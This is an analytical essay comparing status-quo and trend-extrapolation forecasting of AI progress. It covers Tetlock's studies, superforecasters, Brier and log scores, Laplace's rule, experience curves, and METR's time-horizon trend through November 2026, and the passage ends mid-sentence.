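# Status-quo forecasting and trend extrapolation: how generalist forecasters and AI experts predict AI progress, and who has been more accurate

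## The two kinds of forecaster and how forecasts are scored

People who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) tend to rely on one of two assumptions. Some assume the world will stay roughly as it is, and look at how often similar changes have happened before. Others assume that a measured quantity, such as the computing power used to train AI systems, will keep growing at its past rate. The two assumptions lead to nearly the same forecast when change is slow, but for a quantity that doubles every few months, the forecasts differ several-fold within a year or two.

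Status-quo forecasting, or expecting little change, is common among generalist forecasters, who make predictions across many subjects and whose reputations depend on their accuracy. Trend extrapolation is common among AI specialists who build models of AI progress. Neither label fits everyone in its group, but the difference between the groups is large enough to matter. A 2022 tournament compared superforecasters, the most accurate generalists, with AI experts, and many of their predictions can now be checked.

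### Where superforecasters came from

The generalists' reputation goes back to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected forecasts from specialists in politics and economics from 1987 to 2003. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and the expert divided ten points of likelihood among them. Collins summarizes the results in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book based on the study. The experts, who typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years in their field, barely beat a rule that gives every outcome a one-in-three chance. They beat Berkeley undergraduates, who did very badly, but lost to simple algorithms that assume the recent past will continue. They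 were no more accurate inside their own specialty than outside it.

Simple algorithms beat the human participants across the board in this study, so it supports mechanical extrapolation at least as much as it counts against experts, which is how people usually cite it. The experts answered anonymously and competed for nothing, and Tetlock and colleagues concede that the design gave participants little reason to do their best.

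In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, opened a four-year tournament in which five university-based groups tried to produce the most accurate probabilities for world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which alone made millions of forecasts, according to IARPA (2017). The project recruited thousands of volunteers online, gave some of them about an hour of training, and each year moved the most accurate 2% into elite teams. The members of these teams were the original superforecasters, and there were sixty of them in the tournament's second year.

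About 70% of the Good Judgment Project's superforecasters kept that status from one year to the next, according to *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019). Several specialists the project consulted had expected them to fall back toward the average, as people who had merely been lucky would. So their skill is real, at least on the kind of questions IARPA asked.

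*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) describes the 199 questions from the first two years, which covered political and economic affairs around the world. Forecasters were asked, for example, whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between January 9 and April 1, 2012, and whether Moody's would downgrade Greece's debt before the end of November 2011. The average question stayed open for 109 days and the longest for 418. Most governments and borders don't change in a hundred days, so leaning toward the status quo does little harm to a forecaster's accuracy.

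Evidence quickly becomes scarce beyond that range. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) said that superforecasters looking 400 days ahead were about as accurate as ordinary forecasters looking 80 days ahead, and that the tournament had not asked about much longer periods. On the five-year questions in his earlier research, hardly anyone did appreciably better than chance, and the few who did could not beat simple extrapolation. Many of the disputed questions about AI look five years ahead or more.

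There is also less evidence than commonly thought that generalists beat specialists. The best-known evidence is a remark, quoted by Kokotajlo, that the Good Judgment Project did 25 or 30% better than a prediction market of professional intelligence analysts, who had access to classified information. But analysts specialise, and the tournament's questions covered the whole world, so many of the analysts may have been guessing outside their own field. Much of the underlying data remains classified. Knowledge clearly helped among the project's own volunteers. Mellers and colleagues found that volunteers' scores on a test of political knowledge predicted their accuracy about as well as their scores on intelligence tests.

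### Who counts as an AI expert

The other group, AI experts, is harder to define because it includes people with quite different jobs. Academic researchers publish on particular methods and may never have had a reason to forecast the field as a whole. Employees of the leading AI companies see unreleased systems and know roughly what the next one will cost to train, which is useful evidence, but they also have a stake in the outcome. Safety researchers study how advanced AI could go wrong, and policy specialists study what governments should do about it. Trend modellers are defined by their method, which is to collect measurements, fit a curve and extend it. They may work at a university, a company or a small research group, or independently.

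A survey average for "experts" therefore combines people who forecast in different ways. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute runs a continuing survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* lists its members as more than 330 computer scientists, AI industry experts, economists and policy specialists, plus 60 superforecasters. Few of these people extrapolate trends for a living. An academic who improves one class of algorithm has no more practice at it than a heart surgeon has at projecting national death rates. The panelists also have different views of where AI is going. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that only "some experts" expect AI to speed up its own development so much that its abilities explode.

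Forecasters who extend trends often also predict when those trends will end. In *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting*, a chapter from his university course on forecasting, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt estimated in early 2022 that the growth in computing power used for the largest AI experiments would last about four more years. He also thought that most people underestimate how long trends last.

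### The inside view and the outside view

Steinhardt's chapter opens with a student estimating how long a homework assignment will take. The student considers each problem in turn and decides that the fourth looks hard but should be solvable in two hours. The estimate comes to seven hours in total, even though the last three assignments each took between 12 and 16 hours.

The student's sum of seven hours is an inside view, a forecast based on the details of the case at hand. A forecast based on the earlier assignments is an outside view, and those assignments are its reference class, the set of past cases that the forecaster treats as similar. The distinction comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who wrote of an "internal" and an "external" approach in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977). They explained why the internal approach leads people to underestimate how long a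 plan will take. A building goes up on time only if no delivery is late, no one strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but many are possible. If ten independent mishaps each have a 5% chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

In the 1970s, Kahneman led a team writing a school textbook on decision making, and its members privately guessed that they needed about two more years. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman recalls then asking the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert had known this but had also guessed about two years. The book took eight years, and Kahneman calls it a fluke that the reference class matched so closely. He bases his case for the outside view on the more general argument that a well-chosen reference class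 shows roughly where the answer lies.

The two views can be combined. Kahneman and Tversky proposed starting from the average of the reference class and moving toward the intuitive estimate only as far as the forecaster's past accuracy justifies:

forecast = class average + *r* × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here *r* is the correlation between earlier predictions and outcomes. Suppose a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, similar books average 4,000, and *r* is 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800.

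Kahneman and Tversky also raised an objection to their own method that trend modellers raise about AI. Forecasts of this kind stay near the average and will almost never predict an outcome beyond anything yet observed. They replied that a forecaster who wants to catch the few exceptional cases must wrongly predict that many others will be exceptional too. This is a good answer for books, which come out by the thousand, but a weaker one for a technology with few close precedents. They acknowledged that long-term forecasting always lacks directly relevant base rates (figures for how often an outcome occurred in the reference class).

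### Constant levels and constant rates

A forecaster who takes an outside view must still choose what to hold constant. Suppose the student's last three assignments took 12, 14 and 16 hours. One forecast for the next assignment is the average, 14 hours. Steinhardt calls this a zeroth-order forecast because it assumes that the level stays the same. A first-order forecast would be 18 hours, since each assignment took two hours longer than the one before and this forecast assumes that the rate of change stays the same.

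For the next assignment, the two forecasts differ by four hours. For the tenth from now, the zeroth-order forecast is still 14 hours and the first-order forecast is 36. If the student instead assumes constant percentage growth, about 15% per assignment, the forecast is 67 hours. Trend modellers mostly use this last version, which is a first-order forecast of the quantity's logarithm. The argument over AI is largely about whether to use it or the zeroth-order forecast.

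The two kinds of forecast often conflict because people apply them to different quantities. In February 2020, a first-order forecast of Covid cases implied that the world would be very different by the end of March, while a zeroth-order forecast of daily life implied an ordinary spring, and the first-order forecast was right. Steinhardt's opposite case is the carmaker Tesla, whose revenue grew by about 50% a year from 2015 to 2020. At that rate, Tesla would make up more than half of the US economy by 2035, and in this case he favors the status quo forecast. He leaves his students to work out a rule for telling such cases apart.

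Trend extrapolation can be part of either the outside view or the inside view, although people who argue about AI often equate the outside view with the status quo and the inside view with trends. The Good Judgment Project's training told volunteers to look for comparison classes and also, as Mellers and colleagues report, to identify persistent trends and extrapolate them. Kokotajlo counts the success of trend extrapolation in Tetlock's first study as evidence for the outside view. Yet Kahneman blames extrapolation for his own team's forecasting error, because they projected from the two chapters they had already written, which were the easy ones. The reliability of a trend depends largely on whether it summarizes long experience or a few good weeks.

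### How forecasts are stated and scored

For a yes-or-no event, a forecaster states a probability. For a quantity or a date, the forecaster usually gives a median, which the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below, and an interval. The student might give a median of 14 hours and an 80% interval of 11 to 20. Over many forecasts, about 80% of such intervals should contain the true value. People tend to make their intervals too narrow. Kahneman and Tversky cite studies in which the truth fell outside 98% intervals more than 25% of the time, instead of the expected 2%.

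The two standard rules for scoring probabilities are the Brier score and the log score, and lower is better on both. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the probability forecast for each possible outcome and the result, which is 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it did not. It runs from 0 to 2, but many later studies count only one of the two outcomes of a yes-or-no question, which halves every score. The log score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and it has no upper limit.

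Take two forecasters and one event. The cautious one gives it a 10% chance and the bold one gives it 60%.

| | Brier, if it happens | Log, if it happens | Brier, if it does not | Log, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious (10%) | 1.62 | 2.30 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Bold (60%) | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.92 |

If the event happens, the cautious forecaster's Brier score is (1 − 0.1)² + (0 − 0.9)², or 1.62. If that forecaster had said 1% instead of 10%, the Brier score would have risen only to 1.96, while the log score would have doubled to 4.61, so the choice of rule matters for people who give very low probabilities to unprecedented events. Under both rules, a forecaster who believes the chance is 70% gets the best expected score by saying 70%.

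Kokotajlo calculates that someone who always says 80%, and is right 80% of the time, gets a Brier score of 0.32. In the first two years of the IARPA tournament, the average volunteer scored 0.30, and someone who spread the probability evenly over all the answers would have scored 0.53. The best superforecaster of the second year scored 0.14. Some sets of questions are easier than others, so forecasters' scores can be compared fairly only if they answered the same questions.

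Comparing forecasters also requires many questions. If the event in the table happens, the bold forecaster gets a much better score, but 10% may still have been the better estimate. Over many similar questions, the cautious forecaster gets the better Brier score if fewer than 35% of the events occur. On the log score, the threshold is about 31%. Comparisons are harder for AI questions because their outcomes tend to be correlated. One year of fast progress can resolve dozens of them in the same direction, so thirty questions may provide little more information than three or four.

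## How a forecast from base rates and the status quo is made

To forecast a yes-or-no event from the outside view, a forecaster chooses a reference class of similar past cases, counts how often the event occurred in it, and adjusts this base rate for whatever is unusual about the current case. The forecaster then revises the estimate as news arrives, usually in small steps. Choosing the reference class is harder than doing the arithmetic, and much of the argument about AI forecasts is over which class to use.

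### Will the president finish the term?

In *Base Rates and Reference Classes*, another chapter from his course, Steinhardt asked on November 3, 2021 how likely Joe Biden was to be the US president on November 1, 2024. The simplest reference class is every presidential term up to then. Presidents had completed 49 of those 58 terms, or 84%.

But Biden had already served 288 days, and five of the nine unfinished terms had ended sooner than that. Without those five, 49 of 53 terms were completed, or 92%. Biden was also 78, an age at which the risk of death is about 5.1% a year, according to actuarial tables. That is roughly 15% over three years, which leaves an 85% chance of survival.

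Steinhardt then listed the ways in which a term can end early and estimated each one separately.

| How the term could end | Evidence | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Death from natural causes | 15% from the actuarial tables, less an allowance for Biden's wealth | 10.5% |
| Assassination | 4 cases in 58 (7%), but only 1 after day 288 (1.7%) | 3.5% |
| Resignation, removal or the end of the presidency itself | 1 resignation in 58, plus under 1% for a coup or invasion | 2% |

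The total is 16%, so the chance of completing the term is 84%, the same as in the crudest count. Steinhardt thought the breakdown was useful because it took account of Biden's age, but it relied on a tiny sample of assassinations and several arbitrary choices, such as picking 3.5% as a number between 1.7% and 7%. Biden was still president on the date in question. All the estimates had put the chance of this between 84% and 92%, so the choice among these reference classes made little difference.

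A forecast like this should change even when nothing happens, because less time remains for the event to occur. If an event has a 20% chance of occurring within 100 days, and the risk is the same every day, the chance falls to 11% after 50 days without the event, or by about 0.2 percentage points per day.

### Events that have never happened

If an event has never occurred, its base rate is zero, which is rarely a sensible forecast. Forecasters usually use Laplace's rule of succession instead. After *n* periods without the event, the rule gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) that it will occur in the next one. Under this rule, someone who was late to their first two meetings has a one in four chance of being on time for the third. The rule assumes that the chance is the same in every period and that, before any observations, all values of that chance between 0 and 1 are equally likely.

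To look *m* periods ahead, the forecaster multiplies the chances that each period passes quietly. Most of the terms cancel:

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) × (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3) × … × (*n* + *m*)/(*n* + *m* + 1) = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

The chance that the event happens at least once is therefore *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

The answer from Laplace's rule depends on the length of the periods being counted, as Sevilla and Erdil (2022) show in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*. They imagine a region that has had no earthquake for a decade and ask about the next decade. A seismologist who counts one quiet decade gets a 1/3 chance of an earthquake. A colleague who counts ten quiet years gets 10/21, or 48%, and with ever shorter periods the answer approaches 50%. They disagree because, before seeing any data, the first gave an earthquake even odds in each decade, while the second gave it even odds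 in each year. Sevilla and Erdil avoid the problem by treating time as continuous. After *T* quiet years, their formula gives a chance of *t*/(*T* + *t*) that the event will occur in the next *t* years.

The starting date often matters more than the period. Suppose that engineers proposed a device 70 years ago, began serious work on it 20 years ago and built a prototype 5 years ago, but nobody has sold one yet. The chance that someone will sell one within ten years depends on when the count begins:

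| Start of the count | Laplace's rule, in years | Continuous version |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal, 70 years ago | 12.3% | 12.5% |
| Serious work, 20 years ago | 32.3% | 33.3% |
| Prototype, 5 years ago | 62.5% | 66.7% |

Tom Davidson, who has also written a report on forecasting AI with rules of this kind, discusses when to start the count in *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*. He starts it when the event became much more likely than before, which for nuclear war is when a second country got nuclear weapons. If no date stands out, he tries several and averages the results. For the device, the average is 36%, but that number mostly depends on which three dates the forecaster happened to consider.

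Davidson mainly criticizes Laplace's rule for usually overestimating the chance of unprecedented events. With no observations, the rule gives 50%. It would have implied even odds in 1950 of nuclear war within the year, and even odds that the Gherkin, a London skyscraper, would collapse in its first year. Davidson would replace the 50% with a figure from a broader reference class, such as how often all-out war breaks out between the two most powerful countries. Steinhardt writes such a correction as 1/(*n* + 1/π), where *n* is the number of periods without the event and π is the chance of the event in the first period. If π is 1/50 for nuclear war, the chance for the year after 76 peaceful years is 1/126, or 0.8%. Laplace's rule gives 1/78, or 1.3%.

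The formulas agree better when the event has happened many times. Sevilla and Erdil estimate the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more in Chile between mid-2022 and the start of 2030. With the three most recent such earthquakes, Laplace's rule counted in months gives 76% and their formula gives 62%. With the last 14, which go back to 1906, Laplace's rule counted in years gives about 60% and theirs gives 56%. Forecasts about new technology usually have no such record. They also violate the assumption of a constant chance, since people are working to make the event happen. This is one reason forecasters who apply the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most cognitive work, get such different answers.

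### The evidence from forecasting tournaments

Despite these difficulties, the method does well on ordinary questions. Each year, the Good Judgment Project randomly chose about half of its volunteers for training in comparison classes (another name for reference classes), base rates, combining sources and updating on news. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) reports that the training improved accuracy by about 8 to 10% in each of the four years. Because the assignment was random, the training itself must have caused most of the gain. But the volunteers learned everything together, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much of the gain came from base rates.

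In the last year of the tournament, trained forecasters could tick a box when they had used a comparison class, and those who ticked it more often were more accurate. But people don't report their own reasoning very reliably. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, looked instead at forecasters' written explanations. They trained a program on pairs of explanations, one with a comparison class and one without, and had it estimate how likely each new explanation was to contain a comparison class. Then they compared each forecaster's average estimate with their accuracy.

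In the Good Judgment Project's data, which included 69,263 first forecasts on 481 questions, the correlation was 0.32. This was the highest of any writing feature measured, and it accounts for about a tenth of the variation in accuracy. In a 2019 tournament with 485 forecasters hired online, the correlation was 0.18. Longer explanations were also correlated with better forecasts, but less strongly.

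The best forecasters may be careful people who look things up, so their use of comparison classes may partly reflect skill rather than cause it. The program also relied heavily on words such as "year", "last", "average" and "highest". A forecaster describing a trend would use many of the same words, so the result is better evidence that forecasters should consult the past than that they should expect it to repeat.

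One experiment tested the advice to use base rates on its own, although with language models as the forecasters. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 37 additions to a basic prompt on four models from 2024, using the same 100 questions each time. One addition told the model to start from the historical frequency of similar events and then adjust. It improved the Brier score by 0.011, and a related addition about frequencies improved it by 0.014, the largest gain from any addition. Neither gain was statistically significant, and scores averaged between 0.21 and 0.23 on the version of the scale that counts one outcome. Some of the questions asked whether a temperature or an interest rate would be higher a week later. The historical frequency for such questions is often close to half, so it helps little.

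### Small revisions

Atanasov and colleagues studied how 515 of the Good Judgment Project's volunteers revised their forecasts. The average revision was 20 percentage points. Superforecasters revised by 11 points on average and made about five forecasts per question, compared with two for the other volunteers. The researchers measured these habits on half of the questions and accuracy on the other half, to see whether the habits predicted accuracy. Volunteers who made small, frequent revisions had an average Brier score of 0.29, and those who made large, infrequent ones averaged 0.43.

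This does not mean that forecasters should force themselves to make smaller revisions. When the researchers recalculated the scores with revisions up to 30% smaller, accuracy fell by as much as 4%. About 65% of the volunteers would have done better with larger revisions. Small revisions were mainly a sign of a good first estimate. Base rates probably helped by giving forecasters a reasonable starting point. Trained volunteers made revisions 12% smaller than untrained volunteers did, and this accounted for a little under a third of the benefit of training.

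Atanasov and colleagues caution that the pattern may not hold where large shifts are common. Their example is clinical drug trials, where data come out rarely but can resolve a lot of uncertainty at once. AI may be similar, because a single new model can settle several questions on the day of its release.

### Why "no change" is hard to beat

Most forecasting questions resolve with the status quo intact. This was true of 77% of the Good Judgment Project's questions that had a clear status quo. The proportion is similar in newer sets of questions. For *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues had AI agents write 1,499 questions, mostly from news articles, about events in late 2025. About 71% resolved "no", and the paper reports nearly the same figure for yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus.

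One reason is that people want warnings about rare events. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* counts 2,821 markets on two large betting sites about risks such as military strikes, measles outbreaks and bank failures.

When events are rare, even real insight into which ones will occur improves a forecaster's score only slightly. Suppose that 5 of 100 possible events will occur. A forecaster who gives every event a 5% chance gets an average Brier score of 0.095 on the scale from 0 to 2. Now suppose that an expert picks out 20 events as unusually likely, including 4 of the 5 that occur, and gives the other 80 a 1% chance each. If the expert gives the selected events a 30% chance each, the average score is 0.088, only slightly better than the first forecaster's. If the expert gives them 50% each, the score is 0.120, clearly worse.

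A strong record on questions about rare events is evidence of restraint in predicting change as well as foresight. Such restraint is a skill that many experts lack. But a tournament made up mostly of these questions gives forecasters little practice at recognizing when large changes are normal.

### Rival reference classes

The estimates for Biden's term agreed because every sensible reference class gave a similar answer, but sensible classes often give different answers. Before the 2016 US presidential election, an article gave Donald Trump a 3% chance of winning. According to Steinhardt, its author started with a reference class of candidates who were good with the media but "could never be president". The base rate was zero because none had ever won, which the definition of the class guaranteed. The author then raised the estimate to 3% because Trump was doing well in the polls. Steinhardt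 advises using the simplest class available and adjusting only for factors that are objective and obviously important, or else averaging over many ways of building the class.

Averaging helps more when the candidate classes are broadly alike than when they represent different theories about what is going on. A forecaster asking whether AI will sharply raise economic growth could compare it with all new technologies, almost none of which did so, or with the Industrial Revolution, which did but is a class of one. The forecaster can't choose between these comparisons by counting cases, because judging what AI resembles requires knowing something about AI.

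Specific knowledge can also beat a base rate from a poor reference class. One question in the 2019 tournament was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile between June 20 and September 30. One forecaster wrote about Kim Jong Un's need for attention, and another noted that the last known launch had been in 2017. Applying the continuous version of Laplace's rule to the time since that launch gives a chance of about 15%. Karvetski and colleagues expect forecasters like the second to do better in the long run, but concede that shrewd insight into an unusual leader will sometimes beat a crude reference class that combines unlike cases. Tetlock's slides for *How much better can we get* similarly list both overuse and underuse of base rates as errors.

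### When the status quo is growth

The choice in the homework example, between assuming a constant level and assuming a constant rate, also affects forecasts of whether a growing quantity will pass a threshold.

Laplace's rule can give very different forecasts from the same data, depending on whether it is applied to a level or a trend. Suppose a company's annual sales have doubled every year for ten years and now stand at 600 units, and we want the chance that they will exceed 1,000 next year. Sales have not exceeded 1,000 in any of those years, so the rule gives 1/12, or 8%. But Davidson points out that the rule applies equally to trends. The doubling has not failed in any of those years either, so the rule gives a 1/12 chance that it will fail next year. If it continues, sales will reach 1,200, so the chance of passing 1,000 is at least 11/12, or 92%.

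A forecaster who looks at the sales figures will see that the 8% is silly. The mistake is easier to make when the question includes only the threshold, such as whether an AI system will pass a certain test by a certain date. The event then looks unprecedented, and the question leaves out the growth that would bring it about.

Working forecasters use both base rates and trends as starting points. In *Forecasting Best Practices*, published by the research organization RAND, one forecaster describes starting questions about events with a historical base rate and adjusting it for the current context. Another, Chris Adams, puts the available data into a spreadsheet, uses the trend as a baseline and then asks why it might be wrong.

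People who defend base rates can accept all of this and still argue that most claims of an exception are wrong. Suppose 5 out of 100 such claims are right, and people can make a persuasive case for 80% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Then 4 right claims and 19 wrong ones will be persuasive, so a persuasive claim has only a 17% chance of being right. The 5% is an assumption, and the tournament results don't provide a figure for new technologies because most of the questions were about politics and economics. Still, the argument is a good reason to doubt forecasts of a sudden break with the past. It is a weaker reason to doubt that steady, well-measured growth will continue for another year, because in that case the exception would be for growth to stop.

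## How a forecast from an exponential trend is made

To forecast from an exponential trend, a forecaster chooses a measure of progress, plots it on a logarithmic scale so that exponential growth appears as a straight line, chooses which years to fit, extends the line and adds error bars. Choosing the measure and the years takes judgment. For AI in early 2025, the choice of years alone changed the forecast for late 2026 more than fourfold.

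### From measurements to a straight line

If a quantity doubles every *d* months, its value after *t* months is

*y*(*t*) = *y*(0) × 2^(*t*/*d*)

where *y*(0) is its value today. Something that stands at 10 and doubles every six months will reach 40 in a year and 160 in two. On an ordinary chart this curve gets steeper and steeper, which makes it hard to see whether the growth rate is changing. Taking logarithms gives a straight line with a slope of 1/*d*:

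log₂ *y*(*t*) = log₂ *y*(0) + *t*/*d*

The forecaster fits a line to the logarithms and reads the doubling time off its slope.

Most test scores make poor material for this because they stop at 100%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, therefore measures a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human time, that an AI system completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, describe how METR does it. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest took people a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a certain kind of program, and some of the longer ones took eight hours, such as making a tool for testing trading strategies run much faster. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock, and so did 13 AI models released since 2019. For each model, the researchers fitted a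 curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

The steepness β and the time horizon *h* differ from model to model. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

Finally, they plotted the logarithm of *h* against each model's release date. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, has a horizon of about two seconds, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, has one of about 50 minutes. The horizon grew by a factor of 1,500 in about six years, which is between ten and eleven doublings, or one about every seven months. The line through all the models gives the same rate.

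The level of such a line is less certain than its slope. The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error in the level has a limited effect on the forecast date. If every horizon were wrong by a factor of ten, a trend that doubles every seven months would reach any given threshold about two years earlier or later.

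The scale is a more basic problem. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a measure of AI ability on which one more unit always represents the same amount of improvement, so whether AI is "improving exponentially" depends on the measure chosen. An analysis of METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) supports this. It estimated how hard tasks are for 26 AI systems instead of assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

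The best models crossed this easy stretch between 2023 and late 2024, so part of the measured growth in those years came from the scale. A forecaster who knew this in 2025 would have had a reason to expect slower growth afterward. Lewis's objection weakens forecasts of the horizon itself less than it weakens claims that a longer horizon means proportionally more ability, because a forecast of the horizon needs only a measure that people will compute the same way later.

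A trend can also continue while the measure becomes less relevant to what people care about. METR's tasks have answers that a program can check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. The human times also depend on who is timed. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the staff who maintain it.

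### Progress with time and progress with production

The best-known exponential trend is Moore's law, Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Forecasters now use the name for any technology whose cost or performance changes by a constant percentage each year.

Wright's law, from a 1936 paper by the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright, replaces the calendar with experience. Each doubling of the total number of units ever produced lowers the cost by a constant percentage:

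cost = *a* × *Q*^(−*b*)

Here *Q* is cumulative production, *a* is the cost of the first unit, and a doubling of *Q* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*). Suppose this factor is 0.8, so that each doubling cuts costs by 20%. If cumulative production has been doubling every two years, costs have fallen 20% every two years, and a forecaster who looks only at costs and dates will find that they fit Moore's law exactly. If the next doubling takes four years instead, Moore's law predicts that costs will fall to 64% of today's level in that time, while Wright's law predicts 80%.

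Past data rarely show which law is better, because production of most improving technologies has also grown exponentially. Lafond and colleagues (2017) made forecasts with both laws in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* and found that the errors usually had the same sign and a similar size. The choice matters most when production or investment changes pace, as it has for solar panels and batteries. AI forecasters similarly choose between extending a trend over time, as METR does, and extending it over computing power.

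### Error bars

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far a trend forecast is likely to miss. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock with variance σ². The shocks are permanent, so if a technology is ahead of its old trend, the forecast starts from its current cost and includes no return to that trend.

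The forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the last *m* yearly changes and extends it *h* years. Two errors follow. The *h* future shocks add up, which contributes a variance of σ²*h*. The estimated drift is also off, because it is an average of only *m* noisy changes and so has a variance of σ²/*m*. The forecast repeats this mistake every year, so after *h* years it has contributed σ²*h*²/*m*. Together:

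variance of the error = σ²(*h* + *h*²/*m*)

The table gives the standard deviation, which is the square root of this variance, as a multiple of σ.

| Years ahead | Trend from 5 past changes | Trend from 20 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.3 |

For a forecast one year ahead, a short record is almost as good as a long one. The error from random future changes and the error from not knowing the true growth rate are equal when the forecast extends as far ahead as the record goes back. Beyond that point, the growth-rate error is larger. A short record also gives a poor estimate of σ. Farmer and Lafond correct for this by multiplying the expected squared error by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), which doubles it when there are only five past changes.

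They tested the method by forecasting the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer, as if from earlier dates. The errors grew with the length of the forecast about as the theory predicts, once they allowed for the tendency of one shock to be followed by another in the same direction. But they had dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies, including nuclear electricity, because their costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop. The test is therefore better evidence of how reliably an improving technology keeps improving than of how to recognize one.

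Technologies that improved faster also tended to improve more erratically. On average, σ was a small constant plus about three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. This suggests that forecasts of AI progress should have wide error bars.

### METR's trend from March 2025 to November 2026

In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about one hour. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the announcement of the paper, gave a doubling time of about seven months. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) quotes the exact estimate as 212 days, and 213 days for the horizon at an 80% success rate. METR also warned that progress since the start of 2024 looked faster. A later version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), put the doubling time for models from 2024 at 143 days, a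 little under five months. Estimates of the doubling time from 2024 onward soon became even shorter, so four months is a fair round number for the faster trend.

Twenty months later, these assumptions had led to very different places.

| Assumption from March 2025 | Horizon in November 2026 | When it reaches 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 hour | Never |
| Doubling every 7 months | 7 hours | December 2027 |
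| Doubling every 4 months | 32 hours | October 2026 |

On November 20, 2026, METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported horizons of up to 27 hours. The four-month trend predicted that horizon about a month too early, the seven-month trend predicted it about a year too late, and the status-quo forecast was too low by a factor of 27. The horizon grew from 1 hour to 27 hours in twenty months, which is one doubling every 4.2 months. METR's new estimate of the doubling time is 3.6 months.

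The comparison is not exact because METR has changed its tasks twice. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only 5 of these 31 and estimated the rest. By May 2026 the tasks in this set were also too short for the best models, and METR warned on its dashboard, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The 27-hour figure comes from a new set with much longer tasks.

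If the new tasks doubled the apparent horizon, the comparable figure would be about 14 hours, closer to the seven-month forecast than to the four-month one. Results on the January tasks make this explanation less likely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The seven-month trend implied 3 hours for that month, below the bottom of the interval.

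Error bars also depend on which sources of uncertainty they include. Kwa and colleagues give a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days for the long-run doubling time. Starting from one hour, doubling at those rates gives 6 to 13 hours in November 2026, well short of 27. The interval reflects uncertainty about the past slope, which comes from the limited number of tasks and attempts. It leaves out the chance that the slope will change. Kwa and colleagues called this one of their two main sources of uncertainty, along with whether the tasks resemble real work.

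Farmer and Lafond's method does allow for a run of fast or slow years. A seven-month doubling time is 1.7 doublings a year, and if σ follows the pattern of their other technologies, it is about 1.3 doublings. With six years of data and a forecast 1.67 years ahead, the standard deviation is

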